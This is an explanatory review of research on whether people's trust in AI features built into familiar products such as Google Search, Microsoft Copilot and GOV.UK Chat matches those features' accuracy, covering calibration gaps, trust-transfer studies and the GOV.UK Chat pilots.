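# Generative AI inside familiar products: does trust in the product exceed the accuracy of the AI?

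## What it means for trust to match accuracy

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or code on request. Many people first encountered it as a separate product, such as the chatbot ChatGPT. Companies and governments now also build it into products that people already use for something else, such as search engines, spreadsheets, phone notifications, government websites and medical record systems. The established product is the host product, and the AI function inside it is the embedded feature.

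People have had years to learn how reliable Google Search or Microsoft Excel is, but much less time to learn about the AI features now built into them, which work differently and make different mistakes. A person may carry the old trust over to the AI's text, which researchers call trust transfer, and may believe too much of it if it is less reliable than the product used to be. Someone who distrusts AI in general may instead believe too little of an AI answer, wherever it appears. Telling these cases apart requires comparing what people believe about an answer with how good the answer is.

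### How an embedded feature works

Microsoft describes four steps for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook and related programs. First, the user types a request in the app. Second, Copilot adds material to the request, such as text from files the user has permission to open, and sends it all to a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to write plausible continuations. Third, Copilot processes the model's reply, including by looking up more of the organisation's data and checking for security and privacy problems. Fourth, Copilot returns the text to the app, where the user can review it.

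Much of an answer's factual basis comes from the second step, which Microsoft calls grounding. Microsoft lists the user's emails and files, the web and any attachments as possible sources. Google uses the research term, retrieval-augmented generation, which means that the system first fetches documents and the model then writes its answer from them. In Google Search, the ordinary ranking systems fetch the documents. The model also generates searches of its own, so a question about a lawn full of weeds may trigger searches for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. A customized version of Google's Gemini model works with the ranking systems to produce the summaries, which Google calls AI Overviews.

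Retrieval gives the model sources to work from, but errors can still enter at several points. The search may fetch a poor or outdated page. The model may misread a good page and write an unsupported claim, one that the cited pages do not back up (though it may still be true). Or it may hallucinate, which means inventing something and presenting it as fact. The accuracy that matters to a user is therefore that of the whole process, from search to answer. A model's score on a public test does not measure this, because the same model can do better or worse depending on what the host fetches for it.

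The host product displays the AI's text in its own typeface and layout, so a wrong summary looks the same as a right one. The trade publication PPC Land notes that Google's AI Overviews sit at or near the top of the results page, where users have long expected to find the best result.

### Trust, reliance and the calibration gap

Much of the vocabulary used to discuss trust in AI comes from older research on autopilots and industrial control systems. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, and treats reliance as a behaviour. Trust and reliance often go together, but an operator may trust a system and not have time to switch it on, or an employee may have to use a system they distrust.

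For AI text, trust can be defined more narrowly as a person's expectation that an output is correct. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) call trust in a system's abilities "competence trust" and distinguish it from the belief that an assistant or its developer has the user's interests at heart. Reliance means acting on an output, with or without checking it. Researchers measure trust by asking people about it and reliance by observing what people do.

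Calibration is the match between how accurate people think a system is and how accurate it is. Lee and See give examples of failure in both directions. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call the first error overtrust and the second distrust. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, prefer "undertrust" for the second when the system is a language model, because the error mostly means a missed opportunity.

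A simple subtraction puts a size on the mismatch:

g = p − a

Here p is perceived accuracy, the share of outputs that a person expects to be correct, and a is actual accuracy, the share that are correct. The calibration gap is g = p − a. A positive gap is overtrust and a negative gap is undertrust. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) uses "calibration gap" differently, for the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the model's internal confidence.

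*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A person can overtrust a feature without over-relying on it if, for instance, they check every figure out of professional habit.

### How much weight the host gets

An invented example shows how trust in the host could move the gap. It is an illustration and not a published model, and the numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic. Suppose a user forms an impression of an embedded feature by mixing two things: the remembered reliability of the host, h, and a general belief about how accurate AI is, m. Let w be the weight on the host, from 0 (the host counts for nothing) to 1 (nothing else counts). Then

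p = w·h + (1 − w)·m

Suppose the user remembers the host product as right 98% of the time (h = 0.98) and thinks AI in general is right 70% of the time (m = 0.70), while the AI feature is actually right 90% of the time (a = 0.90).

| Weight on the host (w) | Perceived accuracy (p) | Calibration gap (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | −0.06 |
| 1 | 0.98 | +0.08 |

The gap is zero at w = 0.20/0.28, or about 0.71. Below that weight, the user still trusts the feature too little, and trust carried over from the host makes up part of the shortfall. Above it, the user overtrusts the feature. A study that finds that people transfer trust therefore hasn't shown that they trust too much, because that also depends on a and m. If the feature were right only 65% of the time, this user would overtrust it at every weight, by 0.05 at w = 0 and by 0.33 at w = 1.

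Lee and See's concept of functional specificity is close to w. They call trust functionally specific when it reflects the abilities of a particular sub-function, and say specificity is low when trust reflects the entire system. If a user judges an AI summary by the record of the whole search engine, their trust has low functional specificity and w is near 1.

Any of these quantities can change over time. Citing a 2020 review of experiments, Gabriel and colleagues report that trust in AI embedded in computer systems tends to start high and fall with use, possibly because early expectations exceed performance. That would be consistent with w shrinking as people gain experience with the feature itself, though the review predates ChatGPT. They also point out that people who know an older version of an assistant may underestimate a newer one, which would leave m too low.

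Averages over many users can be misleading here too. Suppose half the users in the example put no weight on the host and half put all their weight on it. The average gap is −0.06, the same as if everyone had w = 0.5. But half of them overtrust the feature by 0.08, and the other half undertrust it by 0.20.

### Knowing which answers to check

A user whose trust matches the AI's average accuracy can still accept every error. For example, a user who correctly expects 90 of 100 answers to be right, but accepts all 100, accepts 10 wrong answers. Checking 10 answers at random would catch one error on average. To catch all 10 errors with 10 checks, the user has to know which answers look doubtful, which is a separate ability from estimating overall accuracy.

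Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, make the same distinction for models' confidence scores. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but lacks discrimination, so its scores are useless for finding the errors.

People seem to have little ability to tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones from the text alone. Steyvers and colleagues showed participants a model's answers to quiz and exam questions, each with the model's explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. To measure discrimination, the researchers calculated how often participants rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. Participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal confidence scored 0.75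 to 0.78. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on those multiple-choice questions, but this may partly reflect how the questions were chosen. The researchers deliberately spread them across levels of model confidence, and the two models got only 50% and 55% right. Someone with a fair idea of how the models did on ordinary questions could have looked overconfident on this set. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are also old by now. The weak discrimination seems likelier to last than the overestimation, because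 participants mostly lacked the subject knowledge to judge the answers, and a newer model would not give them that knowledge. Yona and colleagues argue that checking gets harder for users as outputs grow more sophisticated.

Readers can trust two formats about equally on average but be worse at telling true from false in one of them. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) reports an experiment in which 405 people in Poland rated the credibility of four short health texts, two true and two false, from 1 to 5. The texts were made to look like an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum thread. The average rating was 2.67 for the article and 2.82 for ChatGPT, which was not a statistically significant difference. But article readers rated the true texts 0.99 points above the false ones, while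 ChatGPT readers rated them only 0.53 points above. Nearly all of the difference came from ChatGPT readers giving the false texts higher ratings. This is modest evidence, because the experiment used only four texts, shown as static screenshots, and the article layout also differed in other ways, such as having a photograph.

### What evidence would settle the question

In an ideal experiment, researchers would first establish which of a set of AI outputs are correct. They would then randomly assign people to see the same outputs in different hosts, such as a well-known search engine, an unfamiliar one and a plain page. They would ask participants how likely each output is to be correct, and record which outputs participants check and which they act on. Because the text is identical, any difference between the groups would come from the host. Comparing participants' estimates with the outputs'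 actual accuracy would show whether they trust the outputs too much or too little, and the records would show whether their behaviour matches the trust they report.

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing whether trust in a familiar product matches the accuracy of its AI. Its two experiments, with 1,222 people in total, presented the same information as a Wikipedia entry, a typed ChatGPT answer or speech from Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Half the texts were accurate and half had errors built in. The second experiment also included unbranded versions of all three, and found that format affected credibility but brand made no detectable difference (p = 0.97). Participants in that experiment were worse at telling accurate texts from faulty ones in the chat format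 than in the encyclopedia format, though the first experiment had found no significant difference between the two. Participants rated specific answers as more credible when they seemed to come from a conversational agent, but when asked afterwards how trustworthy each kind of source was, they rated online encyclopedias highest.

That reversal makes it harder to infer trust in an answer from trust in a brand. It suggests that w is small, at least for these products. However, participants in the Wikipedia condition believed they were reading Wikipedia itself, so the experiment compared rival sources more than it tested an AI feature inside a host product. Participants also watched or listened passively, and the first experiment excluded the 44 people who looked facts up, although a test of reliance would need to include that behaviour. Credibility ratings are also not probabilities, so they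 provide no p from which to subtract a.

In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), Huschens, Briesch and colleagues showed 606 people short texts in a ChatGPT window, on a Wikipedia page or in plain type. People rated the texts similarly credible in all three formats. The texts contained no major errors, so the study could not show whether a familiar page makes people accept false statements.

Measuring behaviour is also difficult. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different ideas but measure both in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists finer measures, such as how often people switch from their own first answer to the AI's. These measures show how much people rely on advice, but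 not whether the advice was good enough to rely on. When Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance, they kept 22 of 729 search results, and 20 of the 22 studies used novices.

Even the number of times users check an AI's answers can be a misleading measure of whether their trust matches its accuracy. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), a study of people working through tasks with web search and a chatbot, found that participants almost never verified answers when they used chat alone. It also found no significant correlation between using a verification tactic and getting the right answer. Checking helps only if users check the answers that are wrong and do it well enough to find the errors.

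Most of the available evidence is of other kinds, and each is incomplete. Surveys measure trust, usually in AI or in a brand as a whole. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations in ChatGPT. 49% reported that such errors had not changed their trust, and 31% reported a significant loss of trust. Another 14% were unsure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination, and a survey cannot count errors that respondents never noticed. One respondent trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake would not matter and 70–80% when the answer had to be right, so one person can have more than one value of p. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. Skipping the check is reasonable when the tool is rarely wrong and little is at stake, so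 this figure alone does not show overtrust.

An audit estimates a, the missing accuracy figure, by putting a set of questions to the feature and grading the answers. It doesn't measure what users believe, and its result depends on the chosen questions, which may be harder or easier than the ones people ask. Subtracting an audit's accuracy from a survey's trust score does not reliably give g, because the survey respondents were probably thinking of AI in general, while the auditors were grading one feature on one list of questions.

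Incidents such as a false news summary or a court case over a chatbot's wrong answer show that an error reached users, and sometimes that a particular person acted on it. Incidents alone can't establish how often a feature is wrong, because a thousand published mistakes could be a large or tiny share of its output. Incident reports also seldom record how many people saw the same text and ignored it.

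## Research on how trust passes from one thing to another

Researchers described trust transfer decades before generative AI. Henslin (1968) found that taxi drivers distrusted passengers who associated themselves with a distrusted neighbourhood, even when the passengers were elsewhere. Uzzi (1996) found that business owners in the clothing industry often began dealing with strangers on a third person's recommendation. Stewart (1999), in *Transference as a Means of Building Trust in World Wide Web Sites*, drew on both studies and pointed out that nobody had examined the mechanism closely. Stewart asked whether an unknown web shop could gain trust from its connection to something shoppers already knew.

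### A link from a trusted site

Stewart took a mechanism from balance theory, which the psychologist Fritz Heider set out in 1958. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable when their attitudes to connected things clash, so they try to remove the clash. Suppose a shopper trusts a computer magazine, and the magazine's website links to a laptop seller the shopper has never heard of. The magazine appears to approve of the seller, so distrusting the seller would clash with trusting the magazine. The shopper has no opinion of the seller yet and can avoid the clash by forming a favourable one. Stewart proposed that trust transfers when the shopper forms this opinion.

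The shopper could instead think less of the magazine, which would harm the trusted party, or decide that the link doesn't mean much, which would stop the transfer of trust.

Stewart expected a single link to transfer more trust than one link among a hundred, and expected paid links to transfer less than unpaid ones. Stewart also expected a picture of a shop building to increase trust, because laws and long habit make people comfortable in physical shops, while the web of 1999 had no comparable policing or settled norms. To test the main predictions, Stewart planned to have at least 180 consumers shop for a laptop. They would read pages copied from a trusted site, with no link, one link or several links to invented sellers, and then visit an invented seller's site with or without a picture of a building.

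Stewart (2003), in *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web*, used questionnaires to measure how far participants thought the two organisations did business with each other, how similar they thought the organisations were, how much they trusted the unknown one, and whether they intended to buy from it. The link made the organisations seem more similar and more likely to have a business relationship. Those perceptions predicted higher trust in the linked site, and higher trust predicted a stronger intention to buy. The picture of a building also raised the intention to buy.

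The evidence is stronger for the first step than for the second. Stewart controlled who saw a link, so the link itself must have changed how participants saw the relationship. But Stewart could only measure those perceptions, not assign them, so people who saw a close relationship may have differed in other ways from those who did not.

### Which side gains and which side loses

Stewart and Zhang (2002), in *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction*, used the same method to test whether the type and direction of a link affect trust. Participants visited the websites of a trusted computing magazine and an unknown laptop seller. Some saw the magazine first, and others saw the seller first. The first site showed the other company's logo, labeled "partner" or "advertiser", or showed no logo.

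One prediction was that people judge a pair by whichever member they meet first, so a link from an unknown seller to the magazine should lower trust in the magazine. Earlier studies suggested instead that trust moves from the better-known party to the lesser-known one, so the seller should gain trust whichever way the link points.

A pretest with 114 people examined the labels but not the direction. Seeing any link, rather than none, raised the perceived business relationship by 7.59 points. The partner label raised it by 1.80 points compared with the advertiser label, so the presence of a link mattered about four times as much as its description. A stronger perceived relationship again predicted more trust in the seller. Perceived similarity did not, unlike in the 2003 experiment, so the business relationship seems to be the more reliable predictor of trust.

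*How Hypertext Links Influence Consumer Perceptions to Build and Degrade Trust Online* (Stewart, 2006) examined trust in the organisations at both ends of a link. A perceived relationship between the two raised trust in the less reputable organisation and lowered trust in the more reputable one. The size of these effects depended on the reputation of the organisation that sent the link. This time, Stewart found no detectable difference between links labelled as advertisements and links labelled as partners.

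Balance theory would predict the loss to the reputable side if some people resolve the clash by thinking less of the party they used to trust. For an embedded feature, that party would usually be the host product. It could also be an outside organisation whose name appears in the output, such as the BBC, which complained that Apple's AI summaries of its news alerts were damaging its reputation. The loss of trust also harms users. Someone who stops trusting a search engine's ordinary results because the AI summary above them was wrong may now trust those results too little, even though they are as good as before.

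In these experiments, people seem to have noticed the connection much more than the label describing it, such as "advertiser" or "partner". A short caption may therefore not stop users from treating a feature as part of the product. An AI label could work differently, because it describes how a text was produced rather than a business arrangement.

Two other experiments complicate the finding of harm. Stewart and Malaga (2003), in *Links Are Everywhere*, placed a travel company in a list of other travel companies that were either all well known or all invented. In a pilot with 52 people, average trust in an unknown company was 53.56 in the well-known list, 48.89 with no list and 45.57 in the invented list. The familiarity of the list had a significant effect overall, but no two of these averages differed significantly. Neither list significantly changed trust in a well-known company.

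Stewart and Malaga (2009), in *Contrast and Assimilation Effects on Consumers' Trust in Internet Companies*, found that a familiar company could even gain trust from being listed with unfamiliar ones, at least among inexperienced consumers. They call this a contrast effect, because the familiar company looks better by comparison. The result may differ from the 2006 one because of how participants thought the companies were related. A link from one company to another suggests a relationship, while companies in a list can simply be competitors. If so, a bad feature would put a host product at more risk when users see it as part of the product than when they see it as separate but on the same screen.

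### Why an embedded feature should look like one unit with its host

Much of this work draws on the concept of entitativity, the degree to which people perceive separate things as one group or unit. The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the term in 1958. A family, for example, has much higher entitativity than people queuing at a bank. Lickel and colleagues, cited in Stewart and Malaga's 2003 paper, found that people see intimate groups and groups with a shared task as the most unified, ahead of social categories and loose associations. Groups seen as more unified also tended to last longer and to be harder to join or leave.

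Entitativity, the degree to which a group seems unified, affects trust by changing how people process information. When a group seems unified, people quickly form an impression of it and interpret new information to fit that impression. They also apply what they learn about one member to the whole group and use it to judge other members. Stewart measured entitativity with the two scales described above, perceived business relationship and perceived similarity.

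By these criteria, users should see an AI feature and its host product as a single unit more readily than they see two linked websites as one. This is an inference from the theory, since Stewart's experiments tested links between websites, not AI features. A linked site has its own name, design and often owner, and the link can be removed at any time. Copilot appears inside Word's window, and the same company sells both. Users of Google Search do not choose who supplies the summary at the top of the page. A user who sees the feature and the host as one thing would have little reason to judge the feature separately.

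Studies of services that moved from computers to phones give the inference some support, though they didn't involve AI. In *What drives trust transfer from web to mobile payment services?*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2020) surveyed 491 people about paying on the web and by phone. Trust in web payment predicted trust in mobile payment, and the link was stronger for people who saw the services as one unit. Seeing them as one unit was also directly associated with higher trust in mobile payment. The stronger link would correspond to a larger weight on the host, w, in the simple formula that mixes trust in the host with a general belief about AI.

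*Transition of electronic word-of-mouth services from web to mobile context*, a study of online review services, reports that people saw the web and mobile versions as more of a unit when the two did the same things. Mobile and web payment services do much the same job, but a spreadsheet's AI function does something quite different from its addition function, even though both sit in the same cell. Users who notice this difference may see the AI function and the rest of the spreadsheet as less of a unit than the shared window suggests.

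### From cars and voice assistants to self-driving cars

The most direct test of whether trust transfers to a product with built-in AI concerns self-driving cars. In *Achieving Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Renner, Lins and colleagues (2021) proposed that people judge these cars by drawing on what they already know about ordinary cars and about AI products such as voice assistants. These two sources are close to the two parts of the simple formula, the host product and AI in general.

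Of the 432 people recruited in the United States through an online task marketplace, 379 gave valid responses. Each participant named an AI provider and a carmaker that they knew, liked and found trustworthy, then rated their trust in both companies and in the companies' technology. Next, they imagined that their employer was offering them a company car, either a conventional one or one that could take complete control on the highway. They were told that the AI provider and the carmaker had cooperated on the self-driving car. Finally, they rated their trust in the self-driving car and their intention to use it.

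Both kinds of trust predicted trust in the self-driving car. The table gives the path coefficients. A coefficient of 0.27 means that people who trusted ordinary cars one standard deviation more tended to trust the self-driving car 0.27 standard deviations more, with the other factors in the model held constant.

| What participants rated | Effect of trust in AI | Effect of trust in cars |
|---|---|---|
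| Companies and technology combined | 0.288 | 0.270 |
| Companies only | 0.345 | 0.270 |
| Technology only | 0.264 | 0.292 |
| Technology only, with AI-specific trust questions | 0.160 | 0.377 |

In the first three rows, trust in the familiar product and trust in AI are about equally strong predictors. The last row replaces questions about whether AI is functional, helpful and reliable with questions about whether it is fair and explainable. That change alone makes trust in cars more than twice as strong a predictor as trust in AI. Any estimate of how much people rely on the familiar product therefore depends heavily on how researchers ask about AI. A general tendency to trust people and technology was also a predictor, with a coefficient of 0.302 in the combined model, slightly higher than the coefficient for trust in cars or trust in AI.

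The study's design limits what these numbers can show. Everyone started from companies they liked, so the survey could not show whether distrust also transfers. Everyone also read that the two companies had worked together, so there was no comparison group for whom the connection was weak. Nobody rode in a self-driving car, and all the answers came from one questionnaire in one sitting, so the study can only show correlations between attitudes. Participants' trust in the self-driving car's maker was also so closely related to their trust in its technology that Renner and colleagues had to analyse the two in separate models.

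In a later interview study, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Convergence and its Moderating Effect on Multi-Source Trust Transfer*, Renner, Lins and colleagues raise a problem for trust transfer theory, which usually treats the familiar thing and the unfamiliar thing as separate. When a company builds AI into a car, the familiar thing becomes part of the unfamiliar one. The researchers interviewed 25 car users in Germany for about 15 minutes each and developed propositions about which source of trust would dominate.

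When AI only assists, for example by keeping the car in its lane, they expect trust in the technology to come mainly from the car, because the driver sees and controls the car while the AI stays in the background. When AI does the driving, they expect trust in AI to matter more. The balance could change during one trip, as the driver leaves city streets for a highway. They propose the reverse for trust in the companies, because interviewees credited AI providers with what was new in lightly automated cars but expected carmakers to have mastered AI by the time cars drove themselves.

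Renner and colleagues did not test these propositions, and a sample of 25 mostly young and educated drivers is weak support for them. Still, the propositions suggest a limit to the entitativity argument. If what matters is which part does the work, w could be high for a feature that corrects a word in an email and low for one that writes the whole email, even if both are equally well integrated into the same program.

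### What a trust scale for generative AI measures

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, describe how trust in familiar infrastructure, devices and applications, such as the internet, smartphones and search engines, can carry over to generative AI. They cite Stewart, Gong and colleagues, and Renner and colleagues for this, but their own surveys did not measure whether people who trust their phone or search engine more also trust AI more.

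Sun and colleagues built a questionnaire to measure trust in AI. They cut 72 statements to 22 using answers from 1,546 people in China and the United States, then checked the result on another 1,426 people. The answers fell into four groups: emotional attachment to the AI, trust in its competence, belief in its good intentions and integrity, and perceived risk. Sun and colleagues also sorted respondents into six profiles. The largest, with 53.7% of people, had high trust and low perceived risk. Another profile, with 3.7%, combined high trust with high perceived risk, which suggests that perceived risk is not simply the opposite of trust.

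Those results are relevant here mainly to how trust is measured. Only one of the six statements about competence, that the respondent can trust the information the AI presents, comes close to measuring whether people expect an output to be correct. Others are about whether the AI works quickly or has all the functions one would expect. A person could therefore score high on competence trust while doubting the AI's accuracy. The questions are also about generative AI in general, so a designer cannot infer from a high score what the same person expects from a summary in a particular product.

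### Trust after the first encounter

Stewart's theory is about initial trust, before people have any experience with the new thing. In the 2020 review mentioned earlier, Glikson and Woolley found that trust in embedded AI tends to start high and fall with use.

That pattern may mean that people replace trust in the host product with their own experience, but it would also appear if people expected all computers to be accurate and slowly learned otherwise, whatever product they were using. Researchers would have to put the same feature in a trusted product and an unfamiliar one and follow users over time to distinguish these explanations. If trust came from the host product, users of the trusted product should trust the feature more at first, and the difference between the groups should shrink over time.

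Trust can fall without becoming more accurate. It could fall too far, becoming undertrust, especially if users remember a few striking mistakes. With AI text it could also fall too slowly, because people can only learn from the errors they notice, and the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments were poor at spotting them. A car that brakes for no reason gives its driver much clearer feedback than a summary with a wrong date gives its reader.

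### Transfer without a known accuracy

Almost all of this research measures stated trust or an intention to buy or use something. Stewart noted in 1999 that people may overstate their willingness to buy when they don't have to spend any money. Intentions are also a poor measure of reliance on AI text, where the relevant behaviour is whether someone checks an answer before using it.

A bigger problem for the question of overtrust is that these studies have no correct level of trust to compare with. In Stewart and Malaga's pilot, average trust in the unknown travel company was 53.56 when it appeared among famous names and 48.89 when it appeared alone. Because the company was invented, neither score can be called too high or too low. The same is true of trust in an imaginary company car.

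Transferring trust can also be reasonable. A well-known company has more reason to test a new feature than an unknown company does, because it has a reputation to lose, so its name is evidence about the feature. The strength of that evidence depends on why people trusted the company. Stewart suggested that trust based on a calculation of someone's costs and benefits may transfer less easily, because the same costs and benefits may not apply to their associates. Similarly, people may trust a spreadsheet because it has added up their columns correctly for twenty years, but that record is weak evidence of how well a language model summarises customer comments. Confidence that the company would fix a serious fault carries over better to the new feature.

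Researchers who tested a chatbot on GOV.UK, the British government's website, reported that some users underestimated its errors because of the site's brand. But experiments by Anderl and colleagues, who used texts of known accuracy, found no detectable effect of brand on credibility. This result may differ from Stewart's because the readers had more information to judge by. A shopper considering an unknown laptop seller cannot inspect the delivery or repair service in advance, so a link from a magazine is one of the few clues available. A reader of an AI answer can judge the answer itself, partly by how it is written, so the host's reputation may matter less.

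## GOV.UK Chat: an AI assistant inside a government website

The most direct report of people trusting an AI feature because of the product that hosts it comes from GOV.UK, the British government's website for official guidance on tax, benefits, visas, driving and other subjects. More than 11 million people visit it every week. In 2023 the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the site, began building GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that uses this guidance to answer questions in ordinary language. GDS ran three pilots before launching Chat in 2026, and published findings on the accuracy of its answers and on users' mistaken beliefs.

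### The 2023 pilot

*The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes how GDS tested GOV.UK Chat in five phases. The system fetched GOV.UK pages, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote answers from them. The first three phases were internal, and colleagues from across government tried to make the system misbehave. A dozen users tried it in the fourth, and GDS invited 1,000 people to a live private pilot in the fifth.

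In a survey with 157 responses, nearly 70% of users found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. Experts graded a sample of answers, and GDS concluded that accuracy fell short of what a site like GOV.UK needs. The assistant hallucinated a few times, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. GDS gave no accuracy percentage at this stage.

GDS found that some users "underestimated or dismissed the inaccuracy risks" because they associated the GOV.UK brand with credibility and a duty of care. This goes further than the trust-transfer experiments with invented shops and imaginary cars, because Chat was a real system and GDS had evidence that its answers weren't good enough. These users seem to have trusted Chat too much, partly because it was on GOV.UK. But GDS did not say how many users did this or what it had asked them. Nobody used the same chatbot on a page without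 GOV.UK's name, so some of the misplaced trust may have come from the way the answers were written.

Users who believed in a duty of care were judging the government more than the website's record. They may have assumed that a government wouldn't offer a tool that gets tax rules wrong. That is usually a fair assumption, but GDS was running an experiment, partly to find out how often the tool was wrong.

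### The 2024 redesign

GDS then tried to design the misplaced trust away. In *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024), it lists three mistaken beliefs that it found among users in testing:

- Answers would be wrong only if the user had asked the question badly.
- Answers could not be wrong, because the information came from GOV.UK.
- If an answer was wrong, the user would notice.

The belief about GOV.UK doesn't account for a model misreading a correct page. Users who blame their own questions for a mistake could go on trusting Chat as much as before. Users may also be wrong to think they would notice errors, since participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments were poor at spotting them.

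GDS also tested different logos and layouts, some deliberately provocative, to see which elements mattered to users. Users took the GOV.UK crown logo as a sign that the tool was trustworthy. GDS decided to make Chat look different from the rest of the site, with an avatar, animations, an emoji in the welcome message and the word "experimental", to show users that it was a new kind of product and to protect the GOV.UK brand. If people transfer trust more readily between things they see as one unit, the different look should make them rely less on their trust in GOV.UK when judging Chat, but GDS did not publish a test of this.

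GDS first put a short warning on the start page and then tried a separate "before you start" page, but neither was effective enough. It replaced them with messages that appeared one at a time in the chat, so that users could read each one before the next arrived. Users then had to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more". The messages explained hallucination and the use of training data, and warned that a wrong answer could still sound confident.

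GDS presented these as limitations of all generative AI, so that users would not think they were specific to GOV.UK Chat. The messages were therefore a correction to people's general belief about AI, which is m in the simple formula for perceived accuracy. A user could accept the messages and still think the government's version was unusually good. As GDS describes them, the messages also left out how often Chat's answers were wrong.

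GDS added links under each answer to the pages that Chat had used, with the heading "check this answer". The links began as a list for the developers, who wanted to see which pages the system had picked. Users valued them too, and some followed them for more detail or for reassurance. GDS concluded that the pages had become a mark of credibility. The links could improve calibration if users open them and catch errors, or harm it if just seeing them makes users feel that the answer needs no checking.

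After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that GOV.UK Chat could contain inaccurate information. About a fifth still did not, despite the warnings. GDS says the level of understanding was much higher than in earlier testing, but it had previously asked about this "in a slightly different way". It published neither the earlier figure nor the wording of either question, so readers cannot tell how much of the rise came from the design changes and how much from the new question.

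The question also doesn't measure how often people expect Chat to be wrong. Someone would agree that Chat can be inaccurate whether they expected one answer in a thousand to be wrong or one in four.

### An experiment with and without a warning

In November 2023 the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organisation that applies behavioural science to public policy, ran a separate experiment that isolated the effect of a warning. It asked 5,019 adults in the UK to find information on government webpages. One task was about a landlord who wanted to raise the rent by 35% during a fixed-term tenancy, and the other was about constipation in a child. Each task had three multiple-choice questions, and the page contained every answer.

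In *AI chatbots in public services* (2023), BIT randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the pages. The control group of 1,090 people saw the ordinary GOV.UK or NHS page. Two groups also had a chatbot in the corner, which opened by itself after 15 seconds if they ignored it. One group's chatbot was plain, and the other's had a cartoon character called Arthur. For the last two groups, a chatbot filled the top of the page, and one of these chatbots began with a message about how it was programmed and the limits of AI advice. All four chatbots used an OpenAI model instructed to answer from the relevant page.

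The two whole-page groups differed only in that opening message, so comparing them gives the effect of the warning.

| Share of participants who ... | No chatbot | Whole-page chatbot | Whole-page chatbot with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree that AI is trustworthy | 46% | 59% | 59% |
| found the information trustworthy | 92% | 90% | 89% |
| are confident in their own answers | 78% | 76% | 75% |
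| think government should use AI for such problems | 63% | 77% | 77% |

Having a chatbot on the page raised trust in AI by 13 percentage points, and warning people about its limits did not reduce that increase. BIT concludes that exposure to a chatbot changes attitudes more than knowledge of the risks does.

A warning could still have affected the people who used the chatbot. Only about half of those with a whole-page chatbot sent it a message, but the percentages in the table cover everyone in each group, so any effect on users alone would look smaller there. In addition, the question about trustworthiness concerned AI in general, not the answers participants had just read.

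In its later account of the experiment, BIT says one possible explanation for the 13-point rise is that participants' trust in GOV.UK and the NHS carried over to the AI. Another is that participants with a chatbot found the task easier and may have liked AI better as a result. BIT did not test the same chatbot on a commercial or unknown website, so its data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The size of the rise is also uncertain. The later account gives 63% with a chatbot and 56% without one, while the slides give 46% for the control group and between 53% and 59% for the chatbot groups.

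Trust in the information on the page was slightly lower in the whole-page groups (90% and 89%) than in the control group (92%). Participants could therefore think better of AI in general while trusting the information they had just used slightly less.

The groups with a chatbot also scored slightly lower on the questions than the control group. BIT read the conversations and found that the chatbot hadn't given wrong information. It suggests that the chatbot distracted people from a short, clear page that already held the answers. Participants who messaged the chatbot scored higher than those who ignored it, but this may be because they were more careful people. The warning didn't lower trust, but since the chatbot's information was accurate, that doesn't mean these participants trusted it too much. The result is a bigger problem for GDS, which needed warnings to work on a system that did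 make mistakes.

### How accuracy rose from 76% to 90%

GDS ran two more pilots after the redesign. The first began on the web in November 2024. ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* reports that 30 business pages linked to Chat, which then used OpenAI's GPT-4o. In 2025 GDS tested Chat inside the GOV.UK phone app, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The user numbers for both pilots come from GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

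| Pilot | Users | Questions asked | Survey responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, private | 1,000 invited | not published | 157 |
| 2024, web | 10,136 | 23,838 | 576 |
| 2025, app | 641 | 2,670 | 45 |

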